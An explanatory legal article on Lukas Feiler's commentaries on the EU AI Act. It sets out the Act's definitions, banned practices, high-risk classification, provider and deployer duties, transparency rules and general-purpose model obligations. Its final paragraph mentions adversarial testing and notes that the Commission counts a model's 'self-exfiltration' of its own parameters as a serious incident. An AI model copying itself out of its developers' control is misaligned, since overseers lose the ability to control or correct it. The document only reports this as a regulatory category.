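# Lukas Feiler's commentary on the EU AI Act

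## Lukas Feiler and his two commentaries on the AI Act

Lukas Feiler is a technology litigator and partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Vienna. He has written on the AI Act in two English-language commentaries. An article-by-article commentary is a law book that sets out each provision of a statute and explains how to read it. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

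Feiler and his colleague Beat König wrote the chapter on the Act's definitions for the earlier commentary, which Wolters Kluwer published in November 2024. The later commentary, *The EU AI Act* by Feiler, Nikolaus Forgó and Michaela Nebel, is a book on the whole Act. Globe Law and Business published it on 27 October 2025, about three weeks before the European Commission proposed amending the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

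### Career and clients

Before practising law, Feiler worked as a software developer and system administrator in New York, Vienna and Leeds, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dr. Lukas Feiler*. Sigmund Freud University Vienna's *Faculty Law* adds that he held these jobs as a student and also did a traineeship at the European Commission. He received his doctorate in law from the University of Vienna in 2011 and was admitted to practise in Austria in 2014. He now heads Baker McKenzie's technology practice and AI desk in Vienna. He also teaches AI law and privacy law at the University of Vienna, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Lukas Feiler, CIPP/E*. König joined Baker McKenzie in October 2021. Legal 500's *Baker McKenzie Rechtsanwälte GmbH* lists his earlier work at the Higher Regional Court in Vienna and at a small firm that specialised in class actions.

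Most of Feiler's published cases concern data protection and online platforms, and he usually defends organisations against claims or regulators. In case C-376/22, he represented Google before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Baker McKenzie describes the judgment as the first to establish that only the member state where an online provider has its seat may regulate that provider. He has also acted in more than 25 cases against the privacy activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. According to *Wissen* (2025), the magazine of the law bookseller facultas, noyb was one of the first two bodies that Austria recognised to bring both domestic and cross-border lawsuits on behalf of consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act extends the EU directive on such lawsuits to breaches of the Act, so Feiler and noyb may well face each other again in cases about AI.

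Feiler has also represented public clients, including two Austrian regional governments in a wave of 900 proceedings under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. At least one of his cases already concerns AI, a claim against a financial company seeking disclosure of the logic of its anti-money-laundering algorithm. This background explains why he writes about the AI Act as someone who expects to argue over it in court, though it doesn't show how he reads any particular clause.

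### The AI Act as a law on products

The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are, roughly, machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, and developers build them into many systems. In their introduction, Feiler and colleagues sort these systems and models into five groups. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk AI systems carry the strictest duties. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or has a use listed in Annex III, such as sifting job applications. Generative systems and some biometric systems carry transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry few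 duties. General-purpose models have their own rules, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that lawmakers feared from the most capable models.

A company's duties also depend on its role. According to the definition reproduced on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. If a software house sells a bank a tool that ranks job applicants, the software house is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Importers, distributors and authorised representatives have narrower duties. About a third of the 2025 book's introduction covers these roles, one at a time.

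That introduction treats the Act as an instrument of product regulation. So does Rohrßen (2024), in *KI & CE*, a German journal article whose subtitle describes the Act as the product safety law for artificial intelligence. The EU has regulated machines, lifts and toys by the same method for decades, and for a high-risk AI system it works like this:

1. The legislature sets requirements in general terms. Articles 8 to 15 deal with matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
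2. European standards bodies turn the requirements into technical standards. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission may adopt common specifications to the same effect.
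3. Before sale comes the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider carries it out alone. In other cases a notified body does it, an outside assessor that a national authority has vetted and reported to the Commission.
4. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the two letters that buyers know from chargers and toys. Many systems also go into an EU database.
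5. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate, and order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market.

When a term such as "placing on the market" is unclear, a lawyer who reads the Act as product law looks to how courts and the Commission have read the same words for machinery or medical devices, where decades of practice exist. The Act's final provisions support this reading because, as Rohrßen notes, they amend older EU laws on aircraft, motor vehicles, ships and railways. But some provisions fit it less well. The bans in Article 5 apply to uses as well as to products, and some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A lawyer who starts from fundamental rights will read such provisions more broadly than one who starts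 from product safety law, and the text alone does not settle who is right.

### What authority a commentary has

The EU's Court of Justice ultimately settles such disputes. A national court that is unsure how to interpret an EU regulation can refer the question to it, and a court of last instance generally must. The answer binds national courts throughout the EU. Feiler's Google case reached the Court of Justice this way, when an Austrian court asked how to interpret the E-Commerce Directive.

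The Commission also interprets the Act through guidelines, including those on the definition of an AI system, which it published on 6 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that these are not legally binding and that the Commission will update them when necessary. A court may disagree with them, but they are still influential because companies and authorities consult them first.

Commentaries rank below both. Judges don't have to defer to a commentary and follow it only where they find its argument persuasive. But lawyers and judges in German-speaking countries routinely cite commentaries, and they depend on them most in a law's early years, when there are few judgments to cite. The Court of Justice rarely cites scholars in its judgments. The Wolters Kluwer volume, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* by Forgó, Pehlivan and Valcke, is officially described as "likely shaping the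 Act's interpretation and application in courts". The claim is promotional but not absurd, since judges and regulators helped write the book.

### Two books with nearly the same title

The two works are easy to confuse because both are subtitled *A Commentary* and both carry the name of Forgó, who works at the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Forgó and Peggy Valcke edited the 2024 volume, which more than eighty people wrote. Each chapter names its authors, so readers can attribute the one on Article 3 to Feiler and König. The 2025 book credits Feiler, Forgó and Nebel jointly, and its table of contents does not show who wrote the commentary on each article. The Portobello Bookshop lists Nebel as author and the other two as editors, but the publisher's page for Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025) lists all three as authors.

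Some descriptions date the three-author book to 2024, but the publisher and the University of Vienna both give October 2025. The error may come from the Wolters Kluwer volume or from a third work, *KI-VO*, a 656-page German commentary by Feiler and Forgó that Verlag Österreich published in 2024. *KI-VO* is advertised in the facultas magazine as offering guidance on the Act as an instrument of product regulation, so it shares at least that theme with the English book. Globe Law and Business does not present the English book as a translation.

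Feiler and König published their chapter on the definitions about three months before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The chapter therefore cannot be a reply to the final guidelines, which gives any agreement between the two more weight. The 2025 book came out after the guidelines, but too early to cover the Digital Omnibus.

### How the 2025 book is built

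The book has 501 pages. It opens with a 38-page introduction to the Act, covering scope, product regulation, risk classes, duties by role, support for innovation, enforcement and liability. From page 61 onwards, it gives the text of all 113 articles and 13 annexes with commentary. Article 3, which contains 68 definitions, takes up more space than any other article. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, fills 20 pages, more than twice as many as Article 6, which gives the list its legal effect. Human oversight, a subject of much academic writing, gets four pages, and the duty of AI literacy in Article 4 gets two.

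A comparison with the 2024 volume shows where the three authors made cuts. The page counts are approximate and include the text of the law.

| Part of the Act | Feiler and colleagues (2025) | Forgó and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | 40 | 38 |
| Article 5, prohibited practices | 22 | 88 |
| Article 6, classification as high-risk | 9 | 26 |
| Articles 8–15, requirements for high-risk systems | 31 | 158 |
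| Article 50, transparency | 8 | 48 |
| Articles 51–56, general-purpose models | 22 | 54 |

The two books are about equally long on the definitions, the part Feiler helped write in both. On every other topic in the table, the 2024 volume is at least twice as long, and on the requirements for high-risk systems it is five times as long. Page counts are a crude measure, since layouts differ and a shorter comment can be more useful. Still, the pattern fits the shorter book's intended readers, who according to the publisher include businesses that want "initial guidance and pragmatic solutions". Someone with a hard case on emotion recognition at work, for example, would probably want the longer book as well.

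### Rival commentaries

Several other commentaries compete with it, all of them longer. Martini and Wendehorst's *KI-VO* (2024) runs to 1,178 pages in German and appeared seven weeks after the Act entered into force. *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* (Wendehorst 2024), an article on the Act's consequences for Austria's interior ministry, lists Wendehorst as deputy head of the Vienna department to which Forgó belongs. Zankl's *KI-VO* (2025), also in German, has 1,112 pages by 23 authors, including senior judges, and adds diagrams and practical tips. Both commentaries came out before the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, so the shorter English book had more material to draw on for the definition of an AI system.

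Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a 776-page single-author commentary from Oxford University Press, is the nearest competitor in English. It starts differently, with an introduction that discusses regulatory theory, geopolitics and the legal status of recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The status of recitals matters for the AI Act because lawyers often use them to interpret its vague articles. A newer book with the same title, from Hart Publishing (2026), arranges much of its analysis by theme.

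The Feiler book costs £195 in hardback, and the publisher has put only the table of contents and a short description online. No review seems to have appeared by December 2026. The headings and page counts show what the three authors cover and at what length, but not what position they take on disputed clauses. For the definitions, a free alternative in German is Ukrow's (2025) commentary on Article 3 in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, part of a series from the media regulator of Rhineland-Palatinate.

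## Which AI systems the Act covers, bans or treats as high-risk

Before any duty under the Act applies, a company has to determine whether its software is an AI system, whether Article 5 bans it, and whether Article 6 makes it high-risk. Feiler and his co-authors comment on each of these provisions in books that readers have to buy, so the freely available debate is mainly among the Commission, law firms and academics.

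### The definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by seven elements: it runs on a machine, operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines, and adaptiveness is optional because a system only "may" show it. On autonomy, the law firm Linklaters points out in Conventus Law's *EU*, an article on the Commission's guidance, that most programs, including Microsoft Word, run by themselves once written. Linklaters also doubts that the reference to influencing an environment adds anything to the requirement that a system produce outputs. Most borderline cases therefore depend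 on whether the system "infers".

*How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for data protection officers, places inference at two stages. During development, training derives a model from data. In use, the system derives outputs from new inputs. A spam filter clearly infers, because its rules come from training on labelled emails rather than from a programmer. A payroll program clearly does not, since it only applies a tax table that a programmer typed in. Recital 12 of the Act excludes such programs from the definition of an AI system when their rules are "defined solely by natural persons".

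Linear regression is harder to classify. Suppose a bank fits a linear regression to 10,000 old loans. The computer, not a person, works out the coefficients, such as how far each additional €1,000 of debt lowers the expected repayment. On the two-stage account this is inference. The European Commission took a different view in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. According to the summary in Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI System?*, the guidelines exclude linear regression as a form of mathematical optimisation. They also exclude spreadsheet formulas, classical heuristics such as the minimax method in chess programs, and simple predictions such as an average temperature.

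Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, argue that the criterion remains ambiguous when applied to real software. They trace the wording from the Commission's original draft, which defined AI by its methods, through the OECD's influence to today's functional definition. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Technically simple software can do serious harm in such a role, but the bans and the high-risk rules cover only AI systems, so neither applies to a tool outside Article 3(1). Meinel and colleagues also warn of regulatory arbitrage, especially where a rule-based system contains the results of statistical methods. The bank could do this by copying its coefficients into a spreadsheet, where they would look like a rule written by a person.

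Linklaters thinks the grey area may not matter much in practice, because the uses the Act regulates heavily tend to need technology that is clearly AI. That is probably right for face recognition but less convincing for credit scoring, where banks have long relied on logistic regression, which is closely related to linear regression.

Meinel and colleagues instead propose identifying AI systems by their "limited controllability." This fits the harms better than technical complexity does, but the phrase is not in the Act, and a court would need some way to measure control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, rewrote another definition in Article 3 but did not change the definition of an AI system.

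### Territorial reach and exclusions

Article 2 extends the Act beyond companies based in the EU. It covers providers who place a system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and deployers in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. An American firm that uses an AI system on a server in Ohio to screen applicants for a job in Lyon therefore has to comply.

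The Act doesn't apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, to systems built solely for scientific research, or to people who use AI privately. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties.

For some products, including cars and aircraft, sector laws set most of the requirements and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Union moved machinery into this group in July 2026. The 2025 commentary came out nine months earlier, so it is out of date on this point.

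### The banned practices

Article 5 banned eight practices when Feiler and colleagues published their book. The current list in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview page, has nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face recognition databases
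- emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The Act defines several of these more narrowly than this list does. For example, it bans crime prediction only when the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

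The ban on intimate images and abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it if it markets a system for making such material, or if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the material. Unlike most of the high-risk rules, the rule on safeguards gives providers a reason to consider more than their own intentions.

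Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not mention biometric data, but Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data. The scope of the ban can therefore depend on whether the two provisions are read together, as the Commission reads them.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that infers emotions from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm uses biometric data, but one that infers them from the words a person types does not. The Act's concept of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not identify anyone.

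Article 5 bans software that listens for anger in the voices of call-centre employees. If the same software analyses only the callers, it is lawful under Article 5 but generally high-risk. According to the Commission, the ban does not cover software that searches employees' chat messages for angry wording, though such software may still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring staff.

The objection to limiting the ban to biometric data is that employees have as little power to refuse analysis of their chats as of their voices, and the Act gives the imbalance of power at work as one reason for the ban. Article 5 also refers broadly to systems that infer emotions, although the Act uses the narrower defined term "emotion recognition system" elsewhere. The Commission's reading has some support, since the recital behind the ban discusses biometric data and courts tend to interpret provisions that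 carry heavy fines narrowly. Still, an employer who scans staff messages for mood would be unwise to rely on that reading alone.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6(1) treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the product rule. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The Omnibus also excluded systems that serve only convenience, performance or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The rule would cover software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger, but normally not software that shortens waiting times for the lift.

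Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex covers only specific uses within each area, so a system isn't high-risk just because it operates in one of these areas. For example, evaluating whether somebody qualifies for sickness benefit is a listed use, but suggesting which office should handle the claim is not. The list of uses is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

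By early December 2026, the European Commission had still not published final guidelines on high-risk AI systems. Companies had expected them by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's article *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that comments were open until 23 July and that adoption was due by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte write that there is no formal timetable.

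Much of the draft concerns a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) bases on what the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. General-purpose assistants are hard to classify because they can rank job applicants even if their providers never mention recruitment. The European Commission proposes to treat a broadly marketed system as having high-risk purposes unless the provider excludes them consistently in all its materials. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials promote such uses. DLA Piper (2026) warns that this requirement may be hard to meet, because many providers advertise their tools for recruitment or public sector decisions.

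The definition of intended purpose expressly counts sales material, so a provider who advertises a use can hardly object when that use is treated as intended. But a provider who never mentions recruitment hasn't specified it, and the Act places even foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. Feiler and colleagues place the Act in the tradition of older product law, which helps such a provider. *Brain Products* (C-219/11) concerned equipment that records brain activity and that its manufacturer did not intend for medical use. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that such an object is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. The Commission's draft seems to go further than that ruling, and a litigator would probably attack it on this point.

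### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, and meeting one of them is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of completed human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
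- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as an anomaly in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer may need.

The provider makes this assessment, documents it and registers the system. No authority has to approve the assessment beforehand. In *Hochrisiko-KI in der Bonitätsbewertung, HR, Biometrie und kritischen Infrastruktur*, the Austrian lawyers Anderl and Ciarnau (2026) present the exemption as a way to rebut high-risk status by weighing risks. The European Commission, by contrast, regards the four conditions as exhaustive and wants each read narrowly. It rejects any separate assessment of whether a system is dangerous, so a harmless system that meets none of the conditions stays high-risk.

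Some of the Commission's examples fit poorly with this strictness. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a benefits claim is high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. A system that summarises the claimant's medical reports is exempt, on the assumption that the official reviews the relevant information before deciding. But a summary also influences the decision through what it leaves out, and a busy official may read little else. The Commission insists that a provider cannot escape high-risk status just by adding a requirement for human involvement. It accepts such involvement only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, and the exemption for summaries relies heavily on that evidence.

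The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, health or economic situation. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it does not have to involve a prediction or judgement about them.

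The person profiled doesn't have to be the applicant. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company uses software to find departures from its usual hiring decisions. The software might qualify as a detector of decision patterns, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the exemption doesn't apply.

### A bank's credit-scoring and fraud-detection models

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model that scores applicants for consumer loans and mortgages. Its classification takes four steps:

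1. The model learned its scoring method from past repayments, so it infers and is an AI system. For a regression scorecard, the bank would first have to resolve the dispute over Article 3(1).
2. Article 5 does not normally ban it. A score that rests on income and payment behaviour, and that the bank uses for lending, is ordinary credit assessment. A score that drew on unrelated private conduct could come closer to social scoring.
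3. Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The model does both.
4. The exemption fails because the model profiles applicants. It uses personal data to judge their ability and willingness to pay. A loan officer who takes the final decision does not change this.

The model is therefore high-risk. A model that assesses only companies would not be, since point 5(b) concerns natural persons. The European Commission would also leave out systems that score people only for premium credit cards or for loans it considers non-essential, such as travel loans. Point 5(b) contains no such limit. The Commission derives it from recital 58, which refers to access to financial resources and gives housing, electricity and telecommunication services as examples. But a travel loan also gives access to financial resources, so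 the recital supports the limit only weakly. The limit will matter mainly to specialised lenders, because a bank that uses one model for both mortgages and travel loans stays within the high-risk rules.

If the bank also runs a model that checks applications for forged payslips and suspicious patterns, point 5(b) doesn't cover it, because that point expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The model may well profile applicants too, but that doesn't make it high-risk. The profiling rule only removes the exemption in Article 6(3), and a system that Annex III doesn't list doesn't need an exemption.

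Classification is harder when a bank combines fraud detection with credit scoring. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. In a draft, the European Commission adds that a fraud-detection system stays outside point 5(b) even if its output also informs a credit assessment. But elsewhere in the draft, it treats linked systems as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A bank that feeds its fraud score into its credit model could therefore find support for placing the fraud-detection system either inside or outside point 5(b).

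The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, such as the one at issue in Feiler's case against a financial company, because the Commission does not count money laundering as financial fraud. These tools normally fall outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness. But if a bank links such a tool to its credit scoring and intends it to be used for that purpose, the high-risk rules may apply.

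## The duties of providers and deployers

The introduction to the 2025 Feiler book gives about four pages to the providers of high-risk systems and about two to their deployers, according to the table of contents from Globe Law and Business. The law also places more duties on providers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division by what each party controls. Developers choose the design, the training data and the built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks.

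### What the provider of a high-risk system must build

Suppose a software company develops a model that scores loan applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III, and sells it to banks. Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and update its analysis with what it learns after the sale.

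The software house must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on warnings. If the model gives recent immigrants lower scores because their credit histories are short, and a redesign would fix the problem, a warning in the manual is not enough.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the place where banks will use the system, so a model trained only on German loans may not be fit for Portugal. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

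Articles 11 to 13 require the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale so that an authority can check the system. The provider must also build in automatic logging, so that somebody can later trace what the system did, and tell the bank in the instructions how accurate the model is and where it is likely to fail.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, override it and stop it. A loan officer who sees only the word "reject" can do little of this. Even when the design makes oversight possible, whether it happens depends on the bank using the system.

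Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. For example, a bank that lends only to people the model approves will collect repayment data only on those people, so further training on that data may never correct the model's mistaken rejections.

Article 17 requires providers to cover these duties in a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and internal accountability. A bank that builds its own model can largely rely on the governance rules it already follows under financial services law, but still needs the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

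What these duties require therefore depends largely on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which technical standards are supposed to make concrete. Providers have some time to wait for those standards because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### What the deployer must do

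Under Article 26, a bank that buys the scoring model must use it according to the instructions. The bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system's performance. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

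The bank must also tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers, before they first use the system. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank has to describe:

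- the process in which it will use the model, and how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but doesn't need its approval. If a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers a point, the bank can build on that assessment.

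The choice of which deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment is hard to justify by risk alone. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to do one, although recruitment and lending are both high-risk uses and a wrong rejection can harm someone more than a refused loan.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 prevents companies from changing a high-risk system while leaving the original provider responsible for the result. A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations. According to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, the first is when it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. The second is when it makes a "substantial modification" to such a system and the system stays high-risk. The third is when it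 changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a marketing model to decide on loans.

A bank that retrains a scoring model it bought needs to know whether it has made a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

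If the vendor's assessment already covers a yearly update on the bank's own loans, with fixed variables and limits on how far accuracy may drift, the bank stays a deployer as long as it follows that plan. If the bank instead adds three years of current-account transactions as a new data source, it probably becomes the provider, because the vendor's accuracy and bias tests on the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The bank would then need its own technical documentation, conformity assessment and CE marking. The vendor would no longer be the provider of the bank's version but would still have to supply the information and technical access that the bank reasonably needs.

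An unplanned update that uses the same variables and fresher data is hard to classify. People would not ordinarily call it a new product, but it can change the error rates for particular groups. The Act does not say how large the effect on compliance must be for an update to count as a substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the question is settled, the bank's best protection is a contract that requires the vendor to include retraining in its original assessment.

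The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a related example, in which a company modifies a generative system, for instance with new training data, puts it into service under its own name, and so becomes the provider of the new system. The example combines retraining with rebranding, so it offers little guidance for a bank that keeps the vendor's name.

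### Chatbots and deepfakes

Article 50 contains four disclosure duties, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person interacts directly with an AI system | Provider | Design the system so that the person learns it is AI | The fact is obvious; authorised crime-fighting systems, unless the public uses them to report crimes |
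| A system generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorised crime-fighting systems |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | Systems the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime |
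| A system produces a deepfake, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Authorised crime-fighting uses; for text, human review plus editorial responsibility |

The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, too late for the Feiler book to take them into account.

According to the European Commission, one prominent notice before the conversation is normally sufficient for chatbots. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Companion apps and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat the notice. No notice is necessary when a customer service employee drafts a reply with AI, reviews it properly and sends it.

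AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The second requirement goes beyond Article 50(1), which requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. Disclosing whom the agent represents is sensible for the person negotiating with it, but a provider could argue that the Commission has added this requirement to the law.

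Under Article 50(1), providers need not ensure that people are told they are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission accepts this exception for coding assistants available only to professional developers, but refuses it for systems open to a public that includes children or others who are less likely to realise they are dealing with AI. This protects the people most likely to be fooled, but it leaves little of the exception for consumer products, since children can access most of them. It is also hard to reconcile with a statutory test based on a reasonably careful person.

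Providers of generative systems must mark their output and provide a way to detect the marks. Grammar correction and translation are exempt, but AI-generated summaries must be marked because the Commission treats them as changing the content. In its draft on high-risk systems, however, the Commission treats summarizing a claimant's medical reports as exempt preparatory work. The legal tests differ, but a lawyer challenging that exemption would quote the newer guidelines on marking. Faegre Drinker (2026) explain that a voluntary code on AI-generated content generally calls for several layers of marking, and that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

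Deployers must label deepfakes, and the provider's invisible marks don't fulfil this duty. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer, but a client who merely commissions the advertisement and makes no decisions about AI is not. Private individuals who post deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons don't have to label them either. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a label, but in a form that doesn't spoil the work.

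Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission stretches "existing" to cover people and things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented doctor recommending a medicine would be a deepfake. This interpretation fits the rule's purpose, because such a video can deceive viewers, but it conflicts with the wording, and a court may well give the wording more weight in a case about fines.

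AI-written text needs no label if a human has given it more than a superficial grammar check and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper, for example, does not have to label an AI-written article that its editor has properly checked.

### General-purpose models and the systems built on them

Feiler's commentary covers general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems under separate headings. A model is the trained component. Mätzler and Jokic explain in *General-purpose AI models* that it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to function as a system. If one company trains a language model and another builds a legal research chatbot on it, the first has the duties for models and the second has the duties for systems, including the notice under Article 50. A company that does both has both sets of duties.

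When a developer builds its own model into a system and puts the system on the market, the law treats the model as placed on the market too. The developer therefore cannot avoid the duties for models by selling only a finished application. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* criticises the Commission for not explaining the limits of this rule.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times as many operations.

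Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- draw up technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining
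- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and the training summary. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, so a licence that requires large companies to pay or bars commercial use does not qualify.

### Systemic risk

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. For many language models, the Commission approximates compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion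 parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. Safety measures don't help the provider avoid the classification, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

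Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission counts theft of the model's parameters as a serious incident, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out.

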